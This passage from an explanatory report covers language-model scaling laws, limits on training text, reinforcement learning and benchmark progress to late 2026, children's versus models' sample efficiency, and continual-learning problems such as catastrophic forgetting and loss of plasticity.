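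| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 0.3 trillion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.082 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| Infinitely large, Chinchilla's data | no limit | 1.4 trillion | 0 | 0.075 | 1.892 |
| Ten times Chinchilla in both | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.886 |

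The formula predicts that Gopher will do worse than Chinchilla, despite being four times its size, because Gopher was trained on too little text. Chinchilla did beat Gopher on most tests. The formula also predicts that an infinitely large model trained on Chinchilla's data would do slightly worse than a model ten times Chinchilla's size trained on ten times as much text. This is why a shortage of text worries people who want to keep scaling.

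The returns also diminish. The computing needed for training is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so the model in the last row would need about 100 times as much as Chinchilla. Its loss would be 0.088 lower. This means the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gives to the correct next token would rise from 13.9% to 15.2%, and by this formula it can never exceed 16.2% on text of this kind. Whether that gain is worth the extra computing depends on what the model can do at 15.2% that it couldn't do at 13.9%, which the formula doesn't predict.

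### Why the loss doesn't show which abilities a model has

The loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are easy to predict or depend on the writer's taste. Suppose one token in 10,000 requires a particular skill, such as working out the last digit of a product that the text has not yet given. If a model that cannot multiply gives the right digit a probability of 0.01 and one that has mastered multiplication gives it 0.99, mastery lowers the loss on those tokens by ln 99 ≈ 4.6 but the average loss by only 0.00046. The step from Chinchilla to the model ten times larger lowers the average by almost 200 times as much. A model could therefore follow the predicted curve perfectly whether or not it had learned to multiply.

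OpenAI had mixed success forecasting more than GPT-4's loss. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it accurately predicted the final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing. It also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a set of small programming problems. But on Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model can recognise a sensible bet that happened to lose, larger models had been doing worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

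A lower loss usually goes with better scores on many tests, so the formula is somewhat useful as a guide to overall ability. It doesn't track each ability separately, so a scaling law can neither refute nor support the claim that language models lack a particular one. The formula also covers only text like the training text. It doesn't cover what a firm wrote in last week's internal memo or what happens when a robot drops a plate.

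### The stock of human text

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Will we run out of data?* that people have published the equivalent of about 300 trillion tokens of usable text, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If the trends of the time continued, developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032. They can make it last longer by training on the same text more than once. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) found that for a fixed amount of computing, training on the same text up to four times was almost as good as having new text, though the benefit of further repetition eventually vanished.

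With 300 trillion tokens, the data term in the scaling formula falls to about 0.011, so unlimited further text of the same kind could lower the loss by no more than that. This extrapolates far beyond the models that Hoffmann and colleagues trained and shouldn't be taken too literally, but it suggests that by the time the text runs out, more of the same would do little to lower the average loss. The text that would help is rare or has never been written down, such as an explanation of how an experienced accountant decides which invoice looks odd. Belova and colleagues point out that much valuable writing is also behind company firewalls, and they think the field has prioritized the volume of text over its quality.

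Developers can also train models on text written by models, but this risks model collapse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) found that models trained on the output of earlier models gradually lose the rarer parts of the original distribution. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argued in reply, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, that this happens when synthetic text replaces the human text, and that adding it to the human text avoids the collapse. Keeping the human text makes synthetic text safer to use, but doesn't explain where new knowledge would come from.

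Belova and colleagues propose to address this by generating examples from something that guarantees their correctness, such as a proof checker, a runnable program, or a knowledge graph (a database of facts and the relations between them). A proof checker can certify as many new theorems as anyone has the computing to find. They believe that language models reason deeply only in fields like mathematics and programming, because those fields already have such structures, and that medicine or law would need them too. Building them takes a lot of human work, of the kind Sutton warns against in his "bitter lesson". That work may be worthwhile for drug interactions, but it is hard to see what a knowledge graph for tactful management would contain.

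### Learning from rewards and thinking for longer

Reinforcement learning avoids the shortage of text because the model produces its own attempts and needs only a reward. For *DeepSeek-R1*, the Chinese company DeepSeek (2025) further trained a pretrained model on problems with checkable answers, without human examples of reasoning. The model's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from about 16% to 71%. No scaling law for text would have predicted this gain, since it didn't come from predicting text better.

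Researchers disagree about how much a model learns from reinforcement learning. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, let models try each problem many times and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models, which lacked this training, caught up and often overtook them with hundreds. This suggests that training had mostly helped the models find, in fewer attempts, solutions they could already reach. But Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) reported in *ProRL* that much longer training produced solutions the base model never found in the attempts it was allowed.

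Even on the less favourable reading, the gain matters. A model that solves a problem in 2% of its attempts has a 99.4% chance of at least one success in 256. A mathematician with a proof checker can use that model and throw away the failures. The firm with the travel claims has no checker and can't route an invoice 256 different ways, so for practical purposes a model that succeeds at the first attempt has an ability that the other lacks.

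A developer can also let a model write out more reasoning before it answers, without changing the model itself. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* that a small model with extra time could beat one 14 times larger on problems the small model already solved some of the time. On the hardest problems, extra time did little, and using the computing to train a bigger model worked better. Developers pay for training once, but longer reasoning adds to the cost of every answer. Belova and colleagues think that answering questions already uses more energy than training.

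All of these methods work best where a program can check the answers, so they may get around the data limit without closing the gaps that critics care about.

### The record to late 2026

Progress has not slowed since developers adopted these methods. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses a statistical model to estimate each benchmark's difficulty and each AI system's capability from the scores systems got on the benchmarks they took, so the index can continue after older tests become too easy. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that it had reached 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI found that progress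 after April 2024 was about 90% faster than before, at about 15 points a year, and a later analysis with data to September 2026 gives 14 points a year.

The points have no meaning outside the index. No score corresponds to human-level performance, and 15 points at the top of the scale may represent a different amount of progress than 15 points at the bottom. The index also misses anything its benchmarks don't measure.

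The change was most dramatic in mathematics. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems that can take specialists weeks. At its launch in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of the original 50 problems. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43, then solved the last problem that no AI had managed, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI (2026) reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

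The two percentages are not quite comparable, since Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) says that the correction dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. A correct solution can be marked wrong if the answer key is wrong, so the early score may have been a little too low, but fixing such errors could not by itself raise 5% to 97.6%.

Landgrebe and Smith dismiss rising benchmark scores because test questions leak into training data, tests contain mistakes and developers optimise for the tests. These are fair complaints, especially about OpenAI's result, because OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to many of the problems. But most of the problems are unpublished, Epoch AI withholds some even from OpenAI, and leaks are unlikely to explain a rise that also appears across dozens of separate tests, ARC-AGI's puzzles and METR's software tasks. The result's main limitation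 is that FrontierMath problems have answers a program can check, which makes them close to the ideal case for reinforcement learning. The result shows that anyone who said in 2025 that language models could not do research-level mathematics was wrong, but it is not evidence against the claim that they could not learn on the job.

### What "scaling worked" could mean

GPT-6 Astra differs from GPT-4 in more than size. The record since 2023 is therefore a fair test of putting more computing into whatever currently works, but it is little evidence about what happens when the same kind of model is simply made bigger.

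OpenAI came close to testing the narrower claim in February 2025 with GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time and mainly an advance in pretraining. In *Introducing GPT-4.5*, the company reported that the model scored 36.7% on AIME, a mathematics competition, against 9.3% for the older GPT-4o, so more pretraining helped a lot. But o3-mini, a small model trained to reason, scored 87.3%, so the change of method helped far more than the increase in size on competition mathematics.

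A critic who said in 2020 that predicting text would never be enough can count this as support, and so can a defender who said that no conceptual breakthrough was necessary, since the basic algorithms of reinforcement learning date from the 1980s and 1990s. Both can cite the same chart because neither said in advance which changes would count as "the same approach".

It is hard to separate how much of the progress in language models came from ideas and how much from computing. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that better methods had halved the computing needed for a given performance about every eight months. When Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested the individual innovations on small models for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, they could account for only a small part of that gain. Much of the rest came from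 the change to the transformer, whose advantage over older networks grows with the amount of computing. The transformer would have looked like a modest improvement with little computing, but large amounts of computing would have achieved much less without it.

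## Experiments on learning from few examples

Better methods have cut the computing that language models need, but the models still read far more than any person does. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, estimate that a child hears two to seven million words a year, including other people's conversations. That makes 24 to 84 million words by the age of twelve. Llama 2, a language model that Meta released in 2023, learned from 2 trillion tokens. A token of English averages roughly three quarters of a word, so Llama 2 read about 1.5 trillion words:

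- 1.5 trillion / 84 million ≈ 18,000
- 1.5 trillion / 24 million ≈ 63,000

The model therefore received about 18,000 to 63,000 times as many words as the child. The leading companies rarely publish such totals for their newest models, so outsiders can only guess at the current ratio. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel (2026) says today's models are a millionth as sample-efficient as people during training. If he means words alone, a model would have to be trained on 24 to 84 trillion of them, or about 30 to 110 trillion tokens. That is possible, but it would be a large part of the 300 trillion tokens of usable text that Villalobos and colleagues estimate people have published.

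These ratios depend on stopping at age twelve, which is arbitrary. Children have learned most of their language's grammar by about five, when they have heard 10 to 35 million words by the same estimate. The ratios also leave out what a child sees, touches and does, and whatever evolution contributed. The two learners end up with different skills, too. Llama 2 can write a passable summary of tax law, which few twelve-year-olds can, but it can't tidy a bedroom. A fair comparison of sample efficiency therefore has to hold either experience or skill fixed.

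### Grammar from a child's ration of text

Entrants in BabyLM, an annual competition that began in 2023, train a language model on at most 100 million words. A smaller class allows at most 10 million, about what a child hears in the first two to five years. The organisers supply a collection of children's books, film subtitles, conversations and similar text. One of the main tests, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in a single point of grammar, such as "The keys to the shed are missing" and "The keys to the shed is missing". A model scores a point when it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing earns 50%.

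| Learner | Training text | Score on BLiMP |
|---|---|---|
| ELC-BERT (a 2023 winner) | 10 million words | 80% |
| ELC-BERT | 100 million words | 85% |
| GPT-BERT (a 2024 winner) | 10 million words | 81% |
| GPT-BERT | 100 million words | 86% |
| GPT-2 design | 100 million words | 75% |
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion tokens | 84% |
| Individual people | | about 90% |

On this test, ELC-BERT did slightly better than Llama 2 with less than a ten-thousandth of the text. But ELC-BERT learns by filling in missing words using the text on both sides, and GPT-BERT combines this with ordinary next-word prediction. GPT-2, which uses only the preceding words, as chatbots do, reached just 75%.

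The models also went over their text many times. The first two rounds set no limit on this, and the organisers found in 2024 that models trained with more computing tended to score better. Since 2025 they have limited repeated exposure, in most cases to ten passes. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, explain that memory may let a child learn from a sentence again, but that hundreds of repetitions are implausible. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, think that even ten passes over 100 million words are too many, because a child hears each sentence once. Their objection has some merit, because Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to four passes over a text are almost as good as new text, so an allowance of 100 million words may be worth nearly 400 million.

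Bazin and colleagues' stronger objection is that BLiMP mostly tests common grammar. To turn "The boy who is smiling is happy" into a question, a speaker has to move the second "is" to the front. Moving the first produces "Is the boy who smiling is happy?" Linguists have argued for decades that children hear too few sentences of this kind to learn the rule from examples alone. Bazin and colleagues report that a GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words scored 65% on a test of such constructions. On forming questions, these models hardly beat chance, and training on 50 million words worked no better than training on 10 million. The best BabyLM designs might do better, but the result weakens the claim that language models have already shown that children need no inborn grammar. Bazin and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show that inborn grammar is necessary.

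They also found that speech to children was not consistently better training material than other text. GPT-2 models got the same score on BLiMP whether they were trained on 4.3 million words of transcribed conversations with children or the same amount of Wikipedia text. Bazin and colleagues take this as a sign that models and children learn differently. That may be right, but no one has tested whether children learn grammar less well from language like Wikipedia's, and they might learn it just as well.

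Later rounds have brought little progress under the stricter rules. In 2025, the best version of GPT-BERT, a baseline in the 100-million-word class, beat the winning new entry on the language tasks by 63.0 to 58.4, according to Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*. The 2026 round added a class for English, Dutch and Chinese together. Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Qwenfant*, report that their model ranked first in this class at the time of submission, 11 points above their baseline. Part of the gain came from having a large language model summarise and translate the training text. This is good engineering, but it makes the results harder to compare with children's learning, because the large model was itself trained on far more than 100 million words.

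The BabyLM result that matters most for the wider debate is about in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from a few examples in its input. The organisers had hoped to test entries this way. Charpentier and colleagues concluded that models with so little training data can't reliably learn in context, and kept a test that trains each model further on the task. They cite earlier work which found that induction heads, the parts of a network that continue a pattern from earlier in the input, develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, roughly 20 to 40 times the larger BabyLM training set. So with current methods, a model needs a vast amount of training data before it can learn from a few examples, while a child can do so before hearing 100 million words.

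### Words and the things they name

A toddler learns the word "ball" while looking at balls, whereas most BabyLM entries get only text. In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on what one child saw and heard, using 61 hours of recordings from a camera on the child's head. At Frank and colleagues' figure of 4,000 waking hours a year, that is less than six days of waking life. Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, describe the method. One network turns a video frame into a list of numbers *v*, and another turns an utterance into a list *u*. Training makes the lists for a frame and its own utterance more similar than those for mismatched pairs, by lowering

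−ln( e^(*v*·*u*/τ) / Σⱼ e^(*v*·*u*ⱼ/τ) )

Here *v*·*u* measures similarity, τ sets how sharply differences in similarity count, and the sum covers all the utterances in the current batch. Suppose a frame shows a ball and the batch contains "throw the ball", "nap time" and "eat your peas". If the exponential terms are 6, 1 and 1, the right utterance gets a probability of 6/8 = 0.75 and the loss is about 0.29. A second term scores the choice of frame for each utterance in the same way. Over many scenes, the ball is the thing that keeps appearing with the word "ball", though no single scene is enough to identify it.

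The researchers then gave the network a word and four pictures to choose from. It did well on 22 categories from the child's own recordings but only modestly on 64 categories of unfamiliar photographs. Vong and Lake later trained separate networks on recordings from three children, totaling over 500 hours. The networks learned words from all three sets of recordings, though not equally well.

In *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences*, Frank, Tan and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 2,441 hours of recordings from 48 children. To separate learning to see from learning words, they gave some models a vision network trained on about 1.7 billion internet images, and others one trained only on the children's video. After training on all the recordings, the best model with internet-trained vision chose the right picture 81.6% of the time, compared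 with 25% for guessing. The models with vision trained on the children's video beat chance but did far worse than those with internet-trained vision at every amount of data. The models with internet-trained vision also did better when the test pictures came from the children's cameras, so the resemblance between internet images and the test photographs can't fully explain their advantage.

So a network that can already see well learns common nouns from a few months' worth of a child's waking hours, but networks fall short when they also have to learn to see from a child's video. A commercial AI model checked the frames and found that only about 10% came with an utterance about something visible. A model trained on these frames alone scored 88.8%, higher than one trained on everything. A parent who points might similarly help a toddler pick out the useful moments.

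At one year, children recognise few of the test words, even though they have had more hours of experience than the models. During their second year, their vocabulary grows much faster than the models'. This may be because children get better at learning words, for instance by discovering that names usually apply to whole objects, whereas the models use the same procedure throughout. On a harder vocabulary test for children aged five to twelve, the best model scored only 48%, partly because many of the words never appeared in its training.

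Two other studies address whether these models had unfair help or lacked something a baby has. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) trained a model on a child's recordings in their original order and in a single pass. The model still learned what words refer to, and the paper offers this as an answer to the complaint that machines can replay everything. Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues (*Objects Before Words*, 2026) had software pick out and track candidate objects before the model matched them to speech, roughly as theories of inborn structure suggest babies do. This raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points over Vong's model on frames from that child's video. The gain is small, but infants may have a much better notion of an object than the software does.

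### New combinations of familiar parts

People can learn a lot from a single example because they combine it with what they already know. Suppose in an invented language "mib" means a red circle and "mib torp" means three red circles. Someone who then learns that "lan" means a blue circle will expect "lan torp" to mean three blue circles. Researchers call this compositional generalisation, and critics have argued since the 1980s that neural networks can't do it reliably.

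Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested this in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023). They showed 25 people 14 examples in an invented language of this kind and asked them to interpret new combinations. Their answers followed the rules about 80% of the time. Lake and Baroni then trained a transformer on a long series of small invented languages. Word meanings changed from one language to the next, so the network could not rely on memorising them and had to learn to work them out from a few examples. On new languages it did about as well as the people and made similar mistakes, but it failed when a test required a kind of combination that its training had not prepared it for.

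The study refutes the claim that a standard neural network cannot combine parts systematically. It is weaker evidence that ordinary training produces this ability, because Lake and Baroni designed the network's practice tasks to teach it. Belova and colleagues argue, based on other research, that this kind of generalisation rarely emerges "for free", and that the variety of the training data can matter more than its amount. Unlike the network, the 25 people had not practised on thousands of miniature languages, but they had all spent their lives combining words.

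### ARC's coloured grids

Each puzzle in Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus shows a few pairs of coloured grids, with a hidden rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The rule might be to fill every closed shape with yellow and leave open shapes alone. The test taker has to apply the rule to a new grid and draw the complete answer, and a nearly correct grid counts as wrong.

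Human performance has been the standard for these puzzles from the start. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), *H-ARC* (2024) tested people on all 400 public evaluation puzzles of the original set, now called ARC-AGI-1. For the harder second version, *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) dropped any evaluation puzzle that fewer than two participants solved. So some people can solve each remaining puzzle, but a typical person working alone would probably not solve them all.

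| Version | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 56.0% (best in a table of May 2025) | 98.5% (OpenAI's table, September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0% (same table) | 95.0% (OpenAI's table, September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.50% (March 2026) | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness (September 2026) |

In May 2025, *ARC-AGI-2* treated scores below 5% as noise, and by that standard no system had shown any real ability on the test. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey from March 2026, still put language models below 20% and concluded that broad knowledge and on-the-spot reasoning are separate challenges. Six months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a best score of 95.0%. This is the company's own figure, but even if it is several points too high, the puzzles no longer distinguish the best models from people.

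It is less clear whether the models became efficient learners in Chollet's sense, which accounts for earlier practice. A developer can generate thousands of similar puzzles, check the answers automatically and train a model on them, and the score doesn't show how much such practice the model had.

### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small interactive games and gives no instructions. The player has to win each game after working out what the controls do and what counts as winning. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), written before the test's release, described plans for hundreds of new games that would test exploration, planning and memory. It argued that counting actions would allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and machines learn.

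If a good human player finishes a level in *h* actions and the machine needs *a*, the machine scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) takes the human figure from the upper-median player on first exposure, so the standard is somewhat higher than an average person's performance. Exploratory actions count as much as those that lead to the goal.

| Machine's actions for every human action | Score for the level |
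|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 1.26 | 63% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 5 | 4% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 14 | 0.5% |

Squaring heavily penalizes slow learners. The best score in March 2026, 0.50%, could come from a model that finished every level with 14 times as many actions as a person, or from one that failed nearly every level. Models also gain little by beating people, because each level's score is capped at 115%, which a model reaches by using about 7% fewer actions than the human figure.

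Scores then rose quickly. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported 30.16% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. On 3 September it published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which gives two scores. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness (the software that manages a model's memory, tools and attempts during a test) and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own context-management features.

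The model was the same in both cases, so the extra 37 points came from the harness. In a long game, the record of past moves can grow longer than a model can usefully read, so the harness has to shorten or drop parts of it. If it drops the discovery that the blue button opens doors, the model has to press the button again to relearn this, and every press lowers its score. Good context management can therefore turn a model that learns well but forgets into a system that both learns and remembers well.

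The 62.7% figure is better for comparing models from different companies, because every model gets the same harness. The 99.9% figure is more relevant to what a customer could get a machine to do. It is fair to give a model a good memory system, since people use their own memory when they play. But other companies' models might also score higher with software that suits them, so 99.9% doesn't show how far Astra is ahead. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026), understates the model's contribution. A harness would score nothing without a model, and most of the rise since March also appears in the standard figure.

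Most of the gap in this kind of game closed within six months, which undermines an earlier interpretation of these tests. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* had taken weak results on interactive tests as a sign of "fundamental gaps" in how models explore. Still, the foundation itself says it isn't claiming Astra is AGI, and a short game with clear rules and instant feedback is a favourable setting for learning.

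### What a fair comparison should count

Defenders of language models object that a newborn doesn't start from nothing, whereas a network starts with random weights. On this view, pretraining corresponds to evolution as well as childhood, and only what the finished model learns in use corresponds to what a child learns. Fellous and colleagues note that living things learn over many timescales, from the seconds it takes to get used to a sound to the millennia of evolution. A language model has only two timescales, a long pretraining and quick use with fixed weights.

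But evolution cannot have passed on anything like a trained model's store of facts. The human genome has about three billion letters of two bits each, or roughly 750 megabytes for the entire body. A model with hundreds of billions of weights takes up hundreds of times as much space. The genome can hold a good way of learning and a few useful expectations. If that explains why humans learn so efficiently, the explanation is compact, and engineers might find it. The head-camera results suggest that they haven't yet. Good vision made word learning much easier, but the network needed 1.7 billion images to develop it, and giving the software a head start on objects helped only slightly.

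Richer senses are a better explanation in theory. If the eye sends the brain about ten million bits a second, a commonly quoted estimate, then a twelve-year-old with 4,000 waking hours a year has received over 200 terabytes through one eye. Llama 2's text, at about four bytes a token, comes to 8 terabytes. By this count, the child had far more data than the model, although most of it was repetitive. But current networks can't make good use of such data. BabyLM dropped its separate class for models that also learn from images, partly because no entry had beaten the organisers' own baselines, and Frank and colleagues' networks learned to see poorly from children's video. A camera doesn't record touch, and the network can't choose where to look, so the child may still have an advantage that the recordings leave out.

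A child may also use more computation than the models do. BabyLM limits how many words a model trains on but not how much computation it uses, yet Choshen and colleagues note that, by some estimates, the entries are unlikely to use more than a child's brain does. People might therefore learn more from each sentence because they process it more, which would make human efficiency less mysterious and easier for a company with enough chips to copy.

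Another defence accepts that training is inefficient but denies that this matters. As Patel summarises it, a developer trains a model once and spreads that training over billions of user sessions. If a model reads 50 trillion tokens and then serves a billion sessions, each session's share is 50,000 tokens, about half a novel, whereas every child has to learn to talk from the beginning. On this view, models should be judged by how efficiently they learn within a session. ARC-AGI-3 is the best evidence for this defence, because it measures that efficiency and the best system now roughly matches good human players. But BabyLM's results show that this efficiency depends on the inefficient training, since models trained on a child's amount of text showed hardly any in-context learning.

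Patel himself doubts that the defence works for everything. Sharing the cost helps only where the training data exist, and so far the largest gains have come from tasks that a model can repeat endlessly. His example is the slow progress of computer use. A program can easily check whether an agent ordered the right item from an online shop, but the shop would block a thousand agents from practising on its real website. Developers have to build copies of such sites, though AI may soon do that for them. Nobody can build a copy of an election, a court case or a new company. The results arrive months or years later, and nobody can replay the events to find out which decision mattered. Patel argues that a learner has to be sample-efficient in such work because there are so few samples.

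Defenders can answer that a model might learn how to learn from practice on other tasks, as Lake and Baroni's network did, and then need few examples in politics or business too. Patel calls this an open empirical question. One reason for doubt is that Lake and Baroni's network failed on kinds of combination that its practice had not covered. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't settle the question, because its games give quick feedback and let players try again. A test that could settle it would have people and machines learn an unfamiliar trade from the same few weeks of ambiguous results, and would require the machine to keep what it learned from one week to the next.

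## Experiments on learning without forgetting

To keep learning, a machine has to avoid catastrophic forgetting, which means losing old abilities when it is trained on something new. Researchers first observed this in very small networks more than 35 years ago. *Transformer* mentions some evidence that larger language models may forget even more, so making models bigger may not solve the problem.

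### Two tasks in the same weights

Forgetting happens because a network stores different lessons in the same weights. For example, a network with only two weights could decide whether a hotel bill needs the extra form for foreign invoices. Its first input is 1 for every hotel bill, and its second is 1 for a foreign bill and 0 for a domestic one. The network multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results. A positive total means the bill needs the form. The target total is 1 for foreign bills and −1 for domestic ones.

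| Training | First weight | Second weight | Total for a foreign bill | Total for a domestic bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Foreign bills | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Foreign bills, then domestic bills | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Both kinds together | −1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |

Training on foreign bills raises both weights equally. Training on domestic bills then lowers the first weight to −1. The second weight doesn't change, because its input is 0 for domestic bills. Foreign bills now get a negative total, so the network no longer classifies them as needing the form. Two weights are enough to hold both rules, as the last row shows, but domestic bills alone contain no information about how far the second weight would have to rise to compensate. A language model has billions of weights, so it has much more room, but each weight still contributes to many abilities.

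People mostly forget gradually. According to an influential theory in neuroscience, this is because the brain divides learning between two systems. The hippocampus stores new experiences quickly, in patterns of activity that overlap little, so a new memory doesn't overwrite an old one. The neocortex changes slowly and picks up what many experiences have in common. During sleep, the brain replays recent experiences at high speed, sometimes in new combinations. Dupoux and colleagues note that researchers have linked this replay to consolidating memories and forming general knowledge. In the example, the hippocampus would store the domestic bills and replay them among foreign ones, giving the neocortex the mixed training in the last row.

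A language model's weights change slowly, as the neocortex does, and its input can take in new facts at once, but the model has no mechanism for moving those facts into the weights. The theory suggests that engineers might add one similar to the brain's, though other solutions may also work.

### When a network stops learning

A network that remembers everything could still lose the ability to learn anything new, a problem researchers call loss of plasticity. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia, Sutton and colleagues (2024) measured it in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* with a long series of small tasks. Each task was to tell apart two of 1,000 categories of ImageNet photographs, such as cats and houses or stop signs and school buses, which allows about half a million pairs. The researchers trained the network with 250 passes over 1,200 small pictures, tested it on 200 others and moved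 on to the next pair.

The researchers never went back to earlier pairs, so forgetting couldn't lower the scores. The tasks didn't get harder either, so a fall in accuracy meant the network had become worse at learning. The network got up to 88% right on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, it did only slightly better than a linear network, which only adds up weighted pixel values, and with some settings it did worse. With other designs and training methods, the fall began at different times, but a severe fall was common.

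In another experiment, a network learned to classify pictures, with five new categories added at a time, up to 100, while it kept training on the old ones. At first it did better than a fresh network trained on the same categories, but after 40 categories it began to fall behind, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower. A simulated ant that learned to walk by reinforcement learning did much worse. It improved for about three million steps, then its performance collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every attempt, although neither its body nor the floor had changed.

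Inside these networks, many units had almost stopped responding to anything, and others had become too similar to one another. Training starts from random weights, which provide variety, and long training gradually uses it up. The team's remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps putting some back:

1. After each ordinary training step, the program measures each unit's usefulness *u*, a running average of how much the unit contributes to the next layer: *u* ← 0.99*u* + 0.01 · |*h*| · Σ|*w*|. Here *h* is the unit's output and the sum covers its outgoing weights.
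2. Every so often, it picks the least useful unit and gives it new random incoming weights. It exempts recently replaced units, which need time to become useful.
3. It sets the new unit's outgoing weights to zero, so that the unit doesn't disturb what the network already does.

A unit with an output of 2 and outgoing weights that add up to 3 contributes 6. A unit with the same weights and an output of 0.01 contributes only 0.03, so it is a good candidate for replacement. In the experiment with 100 categories, the program replaced only one of the last layer's 512 units about every 200 steps, which was enough to eliminate the loss of plasticity. The method also kept the ant improving when combined with a small penalty on large weights.

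Dohare and colleagues conclude that deep learning "does not work" where learning must continue, which is a bold claim given how simple the repairs are. A penalty on large weights, a standard technique, was enough by itself to keep the ImageNet network learning for at least 5,000 tasks. But the network with 100 categories already had such a penalty and still lost plasticity. The results also don't show how soon a large language model would lose plasticity. The team could not afford a systematic study of such models, and in a simpler test with handwritten digits, larger networks lost less plasticity. A firm that trained its assistant every night would need five and a half years to reach 2,000 sessions. Continual backpropagation has also not been shown to remedy forgetting, since nobody tested the ImageNet network on its old pairs.

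### Rehearsal, protection and add-on modules

The most obvious remedy for forgetting is to mix old material with the new, as in the last row of the table. The most thorough way to do this is to discard the model and train another from scratch on everything, which Dohare and colleagues describe as the most common way to add a lot of new data. This can cost millions of dollars each time. A cheaper version mixes in only a sample of the old material.

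Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026) show how much rehearsal matters in *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*. They trained a small Llama model on 100 deliberately false facts, and its accuracy on related questions whose answers should have stayed the same fell from 54% to 10%. When they added generated examples of unaffected facts to the training, accuracy was 52%, so developers may not need the original data for rehearsal. They would still have to know which knowledge to rehearse. In a separate experiment with facts about invented events, the largest losses on a general knowledge test were in mathematics, computer science and chemistry, which the training material hardly covered.

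Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, needs no old data during the new training. It makes changes to important weights costly by minimising

L(*w*) = L_new(*w*) + (λ/2) Σ *F*ᵢ (*w*ᵢ − *w*ᵢ*)²

- L_new is the loss on the new task.
- *w*ᵢ* is the value of weight *i* after the old task.
- *F*ᵢ estimates how strongly the old task depends on that weight.
- λ sets how strict the protection is.

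In the hotel example, suppose the penalty pulls on the first weight as strongly as the new lesson does. The weight then settles halfway between 0.5 and −1, at −0.25, and the second stays at 0.5. A foreign bill gets 0.25 and a domestic one −0.25. Both decisions are right, but only by a small margin, and the network never reaches the much better weights of −1 and 2. Each further task leaves fewer weights free to change, because more of them need protection. Dupoux and colleagues compare the method to critical periods in childhood, after which parts of the brain change less easily.

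Developers can also leave the original weights unchanged and train a small added module. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adds the product of two thin matrices, *BA*, to a fixed weight matrix *W*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. If *B* has eight columns and *A* has eight rows, the module adds only 65,536 weights, or 0.4%. Removing the module restores the original model exactly. Google already lets customers adapt its Gemini models this way, but according to Transformer, the method is unsuited to larger changes of skill. A module that learns one task after another can forget earlier ones, while separate modules for each task require a way to choose between and combine them.

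### Keeping lessons outside the weights

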